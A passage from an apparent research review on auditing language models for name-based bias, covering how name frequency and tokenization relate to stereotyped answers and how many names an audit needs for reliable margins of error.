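Pawar and colleagues found that 7% of answers were biased for "uncommon" names, compared with 4% for shared names. They call a name uncommon if it is popular in only one country, so Takahiro counts even though it is one of the most popular names in Japan. They present the gap as agreeing with Wolfe and Caliskan, although Wolfe and Caliskan studied names that seldom appear in training text.

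The two studies also measured different things, since we can't tell from a Japanese lunch suggestion whether a model associates the name with unpleasant words. The gap between shared and unshared names is therefore not evidence about frequency.

The same answers could still be used to test the frequency account, because a name can be popular in its own country and rare in English text. Håkan must be much rarer in English text than Marcus, and it drew over three times as many Swedish suggestions. This would fit the account, but Håkan is also more distinctively Swedish. Researchers would have to count all 900 names in a model's training text and compare names from the same country that are equally distinctive, have the same number of tokens and are not associated mainly with one famous person. They would also have to exclude other uses of the word, such as Virginia the state and James the surname.

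*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often countries appear in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published that text. It keeps a running count at each saved stage of training and combines variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S." Counting names the same way would show whether a model's answers become less stereotyped as it sees a name more often.

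Counting how often names occur can't show whether frequency causes the difference in answers, because rare and common names also appear in different kinds of text. The paper's experiments change how often the countries appear in the training data. A similar experiment could use invented names. Some would appear 100 times and others 10,000 times, in the same mix of contexts, so any consistent difference in the answers would be due to frequency. To measure the effect of a famous bearer, a second set of names would each appear 10,000 times, with the mentions of some names spread over many people and the mentions of others concentrated on one person.

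Auditors who can't train a model could run a simpler check with existing names. In the Wikipedia and book counts, James is about seven times as frequent as Carl, and Carl about seven times as frequent as Tyrone. If frequency were the main cause and each sevenfold difference had a similar effect, a model's answers for James and Carl should differ about as much as those for Carl and Tyrone. A much larger difference between Carl and Tyrone would point to race, class or something else about the names. Auditors would need several such sets of names, because any one name may be unusual in some way.

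## How a name is split into tokens

A name's frequency also affects whether a model processes it as a single token or splits it into more than one. Several studies have found that models respond differently to single-token names and split names. But these differences vary between models and can even reverse within one model, and none of the studies shows that the splitting itself causes them.

### From letters to tokens

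A tokenizer divides text into tokens. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?*, most current models use a method called byte-pair encoding. Before training the model, developers take a large sample of text and treat every character as a separate token. They merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeat this until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

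*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which can be one token, and Emilee, which is split into "Emi" and "lee". The merges in this table are invented, but they show how this difference can arise.

| Merge | Emily | Emilee |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | E · m · i · l · y | E · m · i · l · e · e |
| E + m | Em · i · l · y | Em · i · l · e · e |
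| Em + i | Emi · l · y | Emi · l · e · e |
| l + y | Emi · ly | Emi · l · e · e |
| l + e | Emi · ly | Emi · le · e |
| le + e | Emi · ly | Emi · lee |
| Emi + ly | Emily | Emi · lee |

The vocabulary includes the last merge because "Emi" and "ly" often appear next to each other in text. "Emi" and "lee" do so too rarely to become the most frequent pair before the vocabulary is full.

This procedure treats names like any other string. The Vietnamese name An is usually one token because it is also an English word. A name can also be one token in one model and several in another. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) reports that Nancy is one token in BERT but becomes "N" and "ancy" in GPT-2. BERT's tokenizer uses a related method, WordPiece, which favours pairs that occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies.

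### Putting the pieces back together

A model can still make sense of a word that has been split, because it combines the pieces as it reads. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that normally have their own token and gave each one to a model both whole and artificially split. They then compared the numbers the model had computed for the two versions near its last layer. In the twelve models they tested, most of the recombination happened in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also places it in the early to middle layers, including for words that the tokenizer always splits.

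How well a model recognizes a split word depends on where the split falls. When Llama 2 received "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", its predictions for the next word were nearly the same as for the whole word. When it received "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft", as if the "d" were the start of "draft". Busigin and Pinter ranked the split words by how closely the model's internal numbers for them matched those for the whole words. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time in the top fifth and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth.

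Chatbots still perform fairly well when text is split in ways they were not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues randomly re-split the text of 20 standard tests, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 87.7% and OLMo 2 73.1%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this ability varies substantially between languages, models and tasks, so these English results may be too optimistic for other languages.

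Ordinary splits in a name should cause less trouble than these artificial ones. A tokenizer normally splits Emilee the same way in training text as in a user's prompt, so a model can learn what the two pieces mean together. But tests with right and wrong answers could easily miss a small change in how favourably a model describes someone.

### Token count, race and gender

An and Rudinger collected 5,748 first names from American voter files. Each name had at least 200 bearers, more than half of them from a single group (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). With BERT's tokenizer, white names and men's names were much more likely than others to be single tokens. With the tokenizers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, many Asian names were also single tokens, probably because they are short, averaging 4.4 letters compared with 6.5 for Black names and 6.4 for Hispanic names. Token count could therefore explain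 some differences that look like effects of race.

To separate the two, the researchers sorted 686 names into 24 groups by race, gender and the number of tokens BERT splits them into (one, two or three). They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday life and generated millions of wrong answers. For each name, they recorded the percentage of wrong answers containing a particular word that the model chose. With Nichelle in the question, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or about 3%. Doing this for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 percentages.

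An and Rudinger then tested whether a name's profile predicted its group. For any two groups, they averaged the profiles of three random names from each and assigned every name to the group with the closer average. If the model treated the two groups alike, these assignments would be right about half the time. For BERT, they were right almost every time for most pairs of groups, including pairs that differed only in race or only in token count. Race and token count were therefore each linked to the model's answers even when the other was held fixed. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

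The researchers did not control for frequency, and single-token names were more common in the training text, so the apparent effect of token count could be an effect of frequency. Near-perfect sorting is also weak evidence of harm. With 736 percentages per name, many tiny but consistent differences are enough to tell two groups apart, even if neither group gets more negative answers overall.

An and Rudinger also tried to remove the differences by retraining BERT on questions in which names from all the groups appeared equally often. The groups remained easy to tell apart, which suggests that most of the differences came from pre-training.

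### Which names get their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, through 12 tokenizers from current models, including GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Only 23,095 names (4.6%) were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 (0.8%) were in all 12. The share of people with a single-token name must be much higher, because common names are the most likely to be a single token.

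These counts use a loose criterion. A name qualified if any of eight forms, which varied in capitalisation and in whether a space came first, was a single token. If only the usual form in running text is counted, capitalised and with a space before it, the GPT-5 count falls from 13,575 names to 6,769.

For a closer comparison, the researchers chose 7,469 fairly common names that clearly pointed to one group. The table shows the share of these names that were a single token in at least one tokenizer.

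| Group | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% |

Nayeem and Rafiei then used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor mattered with the others held constant. An odds ratio above 1 means a name is more likely to be a single token.

| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
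|---|---|---|
| More bearers (one standard deviation, log scale) | 2.94 | 2.74–3.15 |
| More letters (one standard deviation) | 0.51 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Black rather than white | 0.42 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Hispanic rather than white | 0.47 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander rather than white | 1.55 | 1.26–1.91 |
| Male rather than female | 3.36 | 2.98–3.78 |

If a white name has a 50% chance of being a single token, a Black name with the same gender, length and number of bearers has about a 30% chance.

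Differences by race and gender can remain after adjustment even if the tokenizer uses neither. The statistical model adjusts for how many registered voters in Florida have a name, while the tokenizer's merges depend on how often the name's letters occur together in text. If books and news reports mention men more often than women, a man's name will occur more often than a woman's name with the same number of bearers. Asian names may be split into fewer tokens than their Florida counts predict because many are rare there but common in text from the rest of the world.

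### Scoring matched pairs

To test whether token count is linked to how a model judges people, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in all three of the models they used: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B. The other was split into two or three tokens in all three. Both names belonged to the same one of eight groups (four racial or ethnic groups, each divided by gender), with 25 pairs per group. Within each group, the researchers chose the pairs with the lowest values of

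*mismatch = |difference in log(number of bearers)| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ*

The race share and gender share measure a name's distinctiveness.

The models received a short file on a person and then the start of a sentence, "In one adjective, [name] seems". The person was applying for a graduate fellowship, applying for a software internship, seeing a doctor about chest discomfort, or requesting a business loan. Each of these four situations had three versions, with strong, borderline or weak evidence.

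The researchers' method, NameTrace, takes the hidden state, the list of numbers a model has computed for the text so far, from one of the middle layers. It converts these numbers into probabilities for a short list of adjectives and calculates

*score = sum over all adjectives of (probability of the adjective × weight of the adjective)*

The weights come from a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. For the fellowship, "excellent" counts 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For the patient, the signs are reversed so that a higher score shows greater concern. "Worried" counts 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88.

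The gap for a pair is the single-token name's score minus the split name's score. Nayeem and Rafiei used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and one layer per model, and measured the gaps on the other half.

| Task | Average of three models | Qwen | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
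| Clinical (concern) | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Lending (trustworthiness) | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 |

Moving about three percentage points of probability from "promising" to "excellent" would produce a gap of 0.131. All four averages are too large to be due to chance, but more than 90% of each comes from Qwen. Llama's gaps are small. Ministral's are close to zero, though its lending gap is slightly but detectably negative, meaning it favours the split names.

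The average gaps were positive in all eight groups of names and largest for Black names. For the fellowship, they were about three times as large for women's names as for men's.

### From the middle layers to the output

Users never see the middle layers, so Nayeem and Rafiei also calculated the score from the model's final probabilities for the next word. In those probabilities, the fellowship gap was −0.027, too small to distinguish from zero. The hiring gap reversed to −0.100 and the clinical gap to −0.213, while the lending gap rose to 0.081. The reversals meant that the hiring adjectives were more favourable for split names and the clinical adjectives indicated more concern about patients with split names.

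A larger test with eight models shows the same reversal. At the output, split names had clearly higher scores for hiring adjectives in seven of the eight models and for fellowship adjectives in six. In the middle layers, single-token names had clearly higher fellowship scores in seven models and higher hiring scores in five. Someone who looked only at the middle layers would predict the wrong direction for the hiring adjectives in most of these models.

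The middle-layer gaps also depend on how the researchers measure them. For the eight-model test, they chose the adjectives and layers again and used somewhat fewer pairs. Qwen's layer moved from 18 to 30, its clinical gap grew from 0.170 to 0.984, and its lending gap fell from 0.154 to −0.070 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### New names and edited hidden states

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether the gaps appear with other names. They subtracted the average gap in the first 100 pairs from the gaps in the other 100. This reduced the average fellowship gap from 0.131 to 0.004, the hiring gap from 0.072 to 0.008, the clinical gap from 0.059 to −0.007 and the lending gap from 0.051 to 0.014. A few names with unusual gaps therefore can't explain the averages.

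But this test concerns averages, and token count would be a poor guide to any one name, even in Qwen, the model with the largest gaps. The confidence interval for Qwen's fellowship gap runs from 0.265 to 0.472, which for 100 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.53. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the split name scored higher in about a quarter of the pairs.

In another experiment, with a separate set of 200 pairs, the researchers edited the hidden states. They found the direction that separates favourable adjectives from unfavourable ones inside the model. They pushed the single-token name's hidden state in the favourable direction and the split name's in the unfavourable direction, then asked the model to choose between the two candidates. Then they swapped the directions and asked again. The swap changed the probability of the choice by 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama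 and 0.094 in Ministral. The probability moved as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 in Ministral.

The experiment shows that these directions can affect a later choice, but not that token count normally moves a name far enough along them to matter. The researchers chose how strongly to push, and Llama's choices moved as much as Qwen's even though Llama's natural fellowship gap was only a fourteenth as large.

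### Is the splitting the cause?

A tokenizer gives a string its own token because the string is frequent in text. If two names have equally many bearers but only one is a single token, that name's sequence of letters probably occurs more often in the tokenizer's sample of text. Pairs matched by number of bearers are therefore likely to differ in training exposure as well as in token count, and adding more pairs would not solve this problem. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe this exposure and do not present token count as an isolated cause.

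The letters in a name may also matter. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) studied a search model that scores how well a profile matches a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?". Kong tried to predict how each of 60 names affected part of the score. Short sequences of letters explained about 13% of the variation between names, and race and gender together explained about 11%. Because spelling and social associations are correlated, neither figure identifies a cause. In a small side test, swapping names changed the total score by 11% on average and substituting invented strings changed it by 14%, so the score can evidently change even when the change of string has no clear social meaning.

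*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of tokenization on how likely a model is to write a string, though not on what the model associates with a person. The method relies on a tokenizer's vocabulary stopping at an arbitrary size. The last strings to get their own token are almost as frequent as the first ones to miss out, so a sudden jump in the model's predictions at that cutoff must come from tokenization. In a very small model, having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, still small by current standards, the factor was about 2.7.

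In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) studied uncommon pronouns such as "xe", several forms of which tokenizers split because they are rare. Models given extra training on these pronouns used them correctly 14.1% of the time with ordinary tokens, and up to 58.4% of the time when the researchers gave each form its own token before that training. This shows that splitting can interfere with learning how to use a word, at least when the word is rare and the model is small.

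The same approach would work for names. Researchers could give Emilee its own token, continue training two copies of a model on the same text, one with the new token and one without, and compare their answers. Splitting Emily artificially, a method borrowed from Busigin and Pinter, would take less computation. The spelling, the people who have the name and the training text would stay the same, so any consistent change in the answers would be due to the split. But the split would be unfamiliar to the model, so it might affect the answers more than the ordinary split of Emilee does.

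### A study that found no difference

Token count made no visible difference when Bhetwal and colleagues had five small models choose the name that better fitted a sentence. The names the models chose most often had about as many tokens on average as the others. The researchers based this comparison on a chart and then left token count out of their statistical model, so they did not estimate its effect with popularity and gender held constant.

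That omission matters because two of the preferences they found could have offset each other in the average token count. All five models leaned towards popular names, which tend to have fewer tokens, and towards women's names, which by Nayeem and Rafiei's count are more often split. The average could therefore stay level even if token count had an effect of its own. The names also came from lists of the 500 most popular for each gender and decade, which probably contain few names with many tokens.

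The task may also have kept any effect small. Lesci and colleagues found that models are more likely to write a string when it is a single token, but this may hardly matter when the model only has to copy one of two names already in the prompt. The models also strongly favoured whichever name came first.

The null result and the NameTrace gaps are therefore compatible. A model can represent two names differently in its middle layers without choosing one over the other. This is especially plausible here because the fellowship gap shrinks and the hiring and clinical gaps reverse by the output, and because all the middle-layer gaps were small in two of the three main models. Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence that token count can affect a choice between names, since they partly attributed models' preferences among Chinese names to how the models split them. Bhetwal and colleagues could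 test this on the 300,000 answers they already have by adding token count to their statistical model.

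## How many names an audit needs

A name can be unusual because of the social class it suggests, a famous bearer or the way a tokenizer splits it. An audit that uses a handful of names to represent a group may therefore measure the peculiarities of those names as well as the effect of the group. The number of names needed depends on how much results vary between names within a group. If that variation is a few percentage points, an audit needs dozens of names per group, and collecting more answers for the same few names hardly helps.

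### Names are a sample

An audit of how a model responds to Black names has to use particular ones, such as Jamal and Keisha, and a different researcher might have picked others. The names are a sample from a larger population, like the people who answer an opinion poll, so a claim about Black names in general needs a margin of error that allows for the choice of names.

Psychologists first ran into this problem with words. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark argued that words and sentences differ from one another, just as participants do, and that a statistical analysis must allow for both kinds of variation. If 1,000 people read ten nouns faster than ten verbs, researchers who tested another 1,000 people would become more certain about those twenty words but learn little about other nouns and verbs.

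The mistake is still common. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found that 63 used a sample of words, faces or other items to draw conclusions about a wider category. They knew of no original study in the field that had treated both the people and the items as samples. When they reanalysed several datasets this way, they found that the usual method had inflated test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of them.

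Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, discuss experiments that are closer to name-based audits, in which photographs of particular Black and white people stand for their groups. In a review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), they show that adding participants can't make up for a shortage of photographs. If differences between faces account for 30% of the variation in responses, an experiment with four faces per group and unlimited participants would detect a medium-sized gap (half a standard deviation) only about 20% of the time. With 16 faces per group, it would do so about 70% of the time. In a name-based audit, the names correspond to the faces, and a model's repeated answers correspond to the participants.

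### The margin of error on a group gap

Suppose an audit compares two groups, with *K* names per group and *R* answers per name. Let *s* be the standard deviation between the true averages of names in the same group, and *e* the standard deviation between answers to the same name. Then

*variance of the group gap = 2 × (s²/K + e²/(K × R))*

The standard error is the square root of this. Collecting more answers per name shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more names, so it limits how far extra answers can reduce the standard error.

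For example, suppose *s* is 4 percentage points and *e* is 30 points. The spread of 4 points is about what Pawar and colleagues' figures show for the five names they tested for China. The value of *e* is 30 points if each answer either contains a cultural presumption or doesn't, and 10% of them do, because √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3.

| Names per group | Answers per name | Answers per group | Standard error of the gap (points) | False alarms if the analysis ignores names |
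|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 2.7 | 49% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2.5 | 82% |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 5% |

Ten times as many answers for the same five names reduce the standard error by only 0.2 points. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over fifty names more than halves it, at no extra computing cost. The 95% margin of error falls from about ±5 points to ±2.5. (With only five names per group, the auditor must also allow for a poor estimate of the spread, which widens the margin.)

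The last column shows how often an auditor would report a significant gap when the two groups are equal, if the analysis counts every answer as independent evidence. The rate should be 5%. With five names and 400 answers each, such an analysis gives a standard error of about 1 point instead of 2.7, so nearly half of all audits would raise a false alarm. Collecting more answers makes this worse, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real one barely changes. The tenfold excess in the first row is plausible. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found, in simulated language experiments, that the false-alarm rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

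An auditor can avoid false alarms of this kind by averaging the answers for each name and then comparing the two sets of averages. A mixed model, which estimates the variation between names along with the group gap, also avoids them and can handle more complicated designs. Both methods make the margin of error accurate, but neither makes a short list of names more informative.

One answer per name gives the smallest error for a fixed number of answers, but names aren't free, since someone has to find them and check what people or models associate with them. For a fixed budget, the best number of answers per name is

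*R = (e/s) × √(cost of one name / cost of one answer)*

If adding a name takes as many resources as collecting 25 answers, the best choice in this example is about 38 answers per name. If the spread among names were 1 point instead of 4, it would be 150. The number of names would also matter much less. With 2,000 answers per group, the standard error would be 1.1 points with five names and 1.0 with fifty.

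The formula assumes that answers are independent of each other once the name is known. If an audit repeats a few prompts many times, those prompts are also a small sample, and they set another floor for the same reason.

Audits with many answers and few names are still common. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) sent models a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and varied the founder's name, pronouns and university. Each run of a model involved 5,400 requests but only 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins, so each name received 150 answers. With the values used above, the gap between two origins would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and unlimited repetition with the same names could lower it only to 2.3. The paper lists the small number of names per origin as a limitation. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, used 40 first names for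 each of eight groups. With 40 names per group, unlimited repetition could lower the standard error to 0.9 points.

Researchers can't assign names to groups at random, as they can assign patients to a drug, so the groups may differ in other respects however long the list is. Judd and colleagues point out that such differences generally bias a comparison. If Black-associated names also suggest a lower social class, an audit with 1,000 of them will measure the combined effect of race and class very precisely but won't separate the two.

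Choosing similar names reduces the spread and so makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but the result applies only to names of that kind.

### Missing the affected names

A short list may also leave out the names that draw the most stereotyping. Pawar and colleagues found that a small subset of names drew many cultural presumptions, while most drew few. If a share *p* of a group's names draw many presumptions, the chance that *K* randomly chosen names include none of those names is (1 − *p*)^*K*.

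| Share of names strongly affected | Chance that five names miss them all | Names needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

These figures assume a large pool of names. If a group has only 100 names and five of them are strongly affected, a random sample of 45 is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of the five.

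A skewed distribution can also make the margin of error too small. Suppose 95% of a group's names have the same rate of stereotyped answers, and the other 5% have a rate 18 points higher. The standard deviation between names is then 4 points, as in the earlier example. But an audit with five names from each of two such groups has a 60% chance of including none of the higher-rate names. Even a correct analysis will then give a standard error of about 0.9 points, when the true figure is 2.7, because the sampled names all have the same rate.

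An audit can include an affected name and still fail to identify it. With 40 answers, the rate for a single name has a standard error of 4.7 points, so an 8-point excess could easily be due to chance. An audit meant to find the worst-affected names therefore needs more answers per name than one that measures only the group gap.

Coverage is also hard to predict for real lists because few researchers choose names at random. Many take the most popular or most distinctive names in a database. If distinctive names are more often affected, a list of them will include more affected names than the table suggests, but it will also exaggerate how common affected names are in the group.

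### Do different name lists give the same result?

Another way to test a list of names is to repeat the audit with different ones. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new items, and often more of them, to check that the original result did not depend on quirks of the first set. By this argument, an auditor who reuses the same ten names on a new model has not checked whether the result depends on those names.

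*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind, with 14.8 million prompts. In the prompts, users ask for advice about health, salaries or the law. In one, a user describes unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The models could answer only yes or no, or give a salary as a single number. The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user's race or gender.

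Tonneau and colleagues signalled race in four ways: with a first name, a direct statement such as "User is a Black male", African American English, or an earlier conversation by a Black or white user. About 8.7 million of the prompts contained a name. They took the names from three databases, compiled by Rosenman and colleagues, Elder and Hayes, and Tzioumis. From each database, they chose the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race (Black or white) and gender, and they paired every name with every question.

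The lists are quite different. For Black men, Rosenman's includes Jadarius and Tyquan, Elder and Hayes's includes Marcus and Vernon, and Tzioumis's includes Percy and Roosevelt. Rosenman's list shares no Black names with the other two, which have 17 Black names in common for each gender. No two lists share more than two white names for either gender.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each list of names shifted a model's average answer from its answer without a name, then correlated these shifts between lists. Within each race, the correlation averaged about 0.99 across the three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2). Correlations between names and other signals were lower, such as about 0.84 for direct statements.

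This is weaker evidence than it seems that the choice of list doesn't matter, because the shifts for Black and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99. Most of what the lists have in common must therefore come from something that does not depend on race. It may come from adding any name at all, since every prompt gained a line with the user's name.

Part of the agreement may also come from noise in the answers to prompts without a name, because Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 only once per prompt. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering yes to a question whether or not the prompt includes a name. Its single answer to the prompt without a name counts as either 0% or 100% yes, so the measured shift will be about +70 or −30 points for every list. The lists will then appear to shift together even though names have no effect.

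Two lists can also be highly correlated and still produce different group gaps. The figures in this invented example are changes in a suggested salary after the researcher adds a name.

| Question | Black names, list A | Black names, list B | White names, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$1,200 | +$800 | +$1,000 |
| 2 | −$800 | −$1,200 | −$1,000 |
| 3 | +$200 | −$200 | $0 |

All three columns correlate perfectly, because a constant difference between columns doesn't affect their correlation. But Black names have a $200 advantage in list A and a $200 disadvantage in list B.

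Estimates of the group gap are better evidence. Tonneau and colleagues chart the ratio of Black to white outcomes separately for each list, and the ratios for names tend to be close to 1. The numbers they publish are ranges across all the ways of signalling race, but these still limit how far the name lists can disagree. For salary advice from GPT-5.2, every ratio is between 0.999 and 1.018, so the gaps for any two lists differ by less than 2 percentage points. For health advice from the same model, the ratios vary more, from 0.993 to 1.077.

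The gaps produced by name lists also rarely differed in direction from those produced by the majority of signals, and never did for gender. But three of the seven or eight signals in each comparison were name lists, so they helped form that majority. The safest conclusion is that all three lists produced small average gaps. This is useful evidence about lists of 50 names per combination of race and gender, but it doesn't show that any five of those names would give the same result or that the 50 names have similar effects.

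### Lists that differ in strength

The lists differed more clearly in how often models identified the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to classify the writer of each prompt as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the prompt signalled a Black user.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
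| Names from Rosenman and colleagues | 11.2% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Names from Elder and Hayes | 4.7% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Names from Tzioumis | 4.7% | 11.9% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 recognised the race associated with Rosenman's names about four times as often as it did for Elder and Hayes's, although both lists contain the names that their database links most strongly to each group. A model may therefore not strongly associate a name with a group even when a database does.

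This could affect the size of a gap. Across all signals, GPT-5.2 suggested about $1,240 more when it classified the user as Black than when it classified the user as white, with the question and the intended race held constant. If the model's guess causes that difference, recognition alone would produce an average gap of about $440 for Rosenman's names and $110 for Elder and Hayes's. Both gaps are tiny next to the average suggestions of $82,000 to $94,000, but the first is four times the second. The estimate is uncertain because many of the prompts that GPT-5.2 classified as Black stated the user's race outright, and because the effect was indistinguishable from zero in a further check on the regression.

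If an auditor adds more names from a database whose names the model rarely recognises, the estimate will become more precise, but the measured gap will still be smaller than it would be with names the model recognises.

### An audit with five names per group

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) show in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* what a careful audit with few names can establish. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applications, credit files and emergency patients by rating each case from 1 to 5, making a yes-or-no decision, or ranking four cases. The audit used 12 cases in each field and 40 names, five for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups.

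The researchers planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's, in each field and format. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Black names received slightly higher ratings than white names, by 0.045 points for credit files (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074) and 0.047 points for job applications (0.002 to 0.092). For job applications, an equivalence test ruled out an advantage of more than 0.084 points, just below the 0.090 limit the researchers had set in advance.

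The audit also included a check for whether any single name was responsible for the results. Leaving out each name in turn changed the main comparisons by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. The averages are therefore stable, but the check is not very sensitive to one unusual name. The audit has ten names per racial group, so removing one changes the group's average by a ninth of that name's distance from the average. A name could be 0.18 standard deviations from the average, more than four times the Black-white gap in the ratings of job applications, and removing it would still change the average by only 0.02.

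Another estimate suggests that no name was so unusual. In the mixed model, the standard deviation between names was only 0.004 of the outcome's standard deviation. If the spread is really that small, five names are plenty for measuring the gap.

This figure may not apply to names in general. It measures a name's effect across all five models, so a name that raises scores in one model and lowers them in another would contribute little. The models also gave whole-number ratings at temperature 0, so a slight preference shows up only if it changes the rating, for example from 3 to 4. And a sample of 40 names can easily miss a rare exception. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that, even with these checks, having five names per combination limits what they can say about individual names.

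Their ranking results show how hard it can be to separate names from groups. Every name belongs to one racial group, so with few names it can be hard to tell whether a difference comes from the group or from the names in it. After the main experiment, they collected four times as many rankings of job applications, but one version of their mixed model then attributed variation to the names and gave a confidence interval five times as wide as before. They switched to a simpler model to make the samples comparable, and its results ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants. But the simpler model has no term for variation between names, so strictly speaking this limit applies only to the names they used.

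More names would not have helped with some of the other rankings. When the models were given the same application under four names, they ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked to explain in their own words what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. We can therefore learn little from these ties about how a model would treat the same names in less obvious comparisons.

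### A zero gap and a wide spread

High and low outcomes can cancel out within a group, as in the earlier example of Anna and Beth, so the gap between groups can be small even when outcomes vary widely from name to name. Testing more names makes the group averages more precise but doesn't reduce that variation.

Suppose an audit with 50 names per group and 40 answers per name finds a gap of 0.5 points between two groups. With the same values as before, the margin of error is ±2.5 points, so the true gap is probably no larger than 3 points. But if the within-group spread is 4 points, two names picked at random from the same group will differ by 4.5 points on average. For someone deciding which name to give a chatbot, which name they pick within a group could then matter more than which group they pick from.

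An auditor can estimate the spread from the same answers:

*s² = variance between the measured averages of names in a group − e²/R*

The subtracted part is the variation that chance alone would produce, as in Kline and colleagues' analysis of employers. The estimate needs many names as well. If an audit with five names per group and 400 answers per name estimates *s* at 4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 8 points. With 50 names and 40 answers each, it runs from about 2.7 to 5.4. Both intervals assume a roughly normal distribution, so they are too narrow if a few names are far more affected than the rest.

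A test that finds no difference also does not show that there is none. Kong makes this point about the side test with invented strings, which used only five swaps per condition, too few to show that names and invented strings had equal effects.

The paper by Tonneau and colleagues reports only averages for whole lists of names, but its public data could show how much advice varies from name to name. Each name appeared in 4,440 health questions, 5,000 salary questions and 5,000 legal questions per model. With 4,440 questions, the standard error of a name's share of "yes" answers on health is at most 0.75 percentage points, even with a single run.

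## Which names to choose, and how to find the worst-affected ones

A longer list of names makes an audit more precise, but the result still applies only to the kind of name the researchers chose. Every common way of choosing names leaves some kinds out. Even with a good list, the name that draws the most stereotyped answers probably ranks first partly by chance.

### What each kind of list leaves out

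Many researchers use the most popular names, as Pawar and colleagues did for their 30 countries. Such lists cover most people but leave out most names. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of how language researchers use names, cites a count of 100 years of first names in Israel's population registry. Just 2.93% of the names occurred more than 100 times, but 91% of people had one of those names.

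If rare names draw more stereotyped answers, the average rate across people can be very different from the average rate across names. Suppose common names draw such answers 3% of the time and rare names 15%. With the Israeli proportions, the rate would average about 4% across people and nearly 15% across names. An auditor needs to decide which average to estimate before choosing the names.

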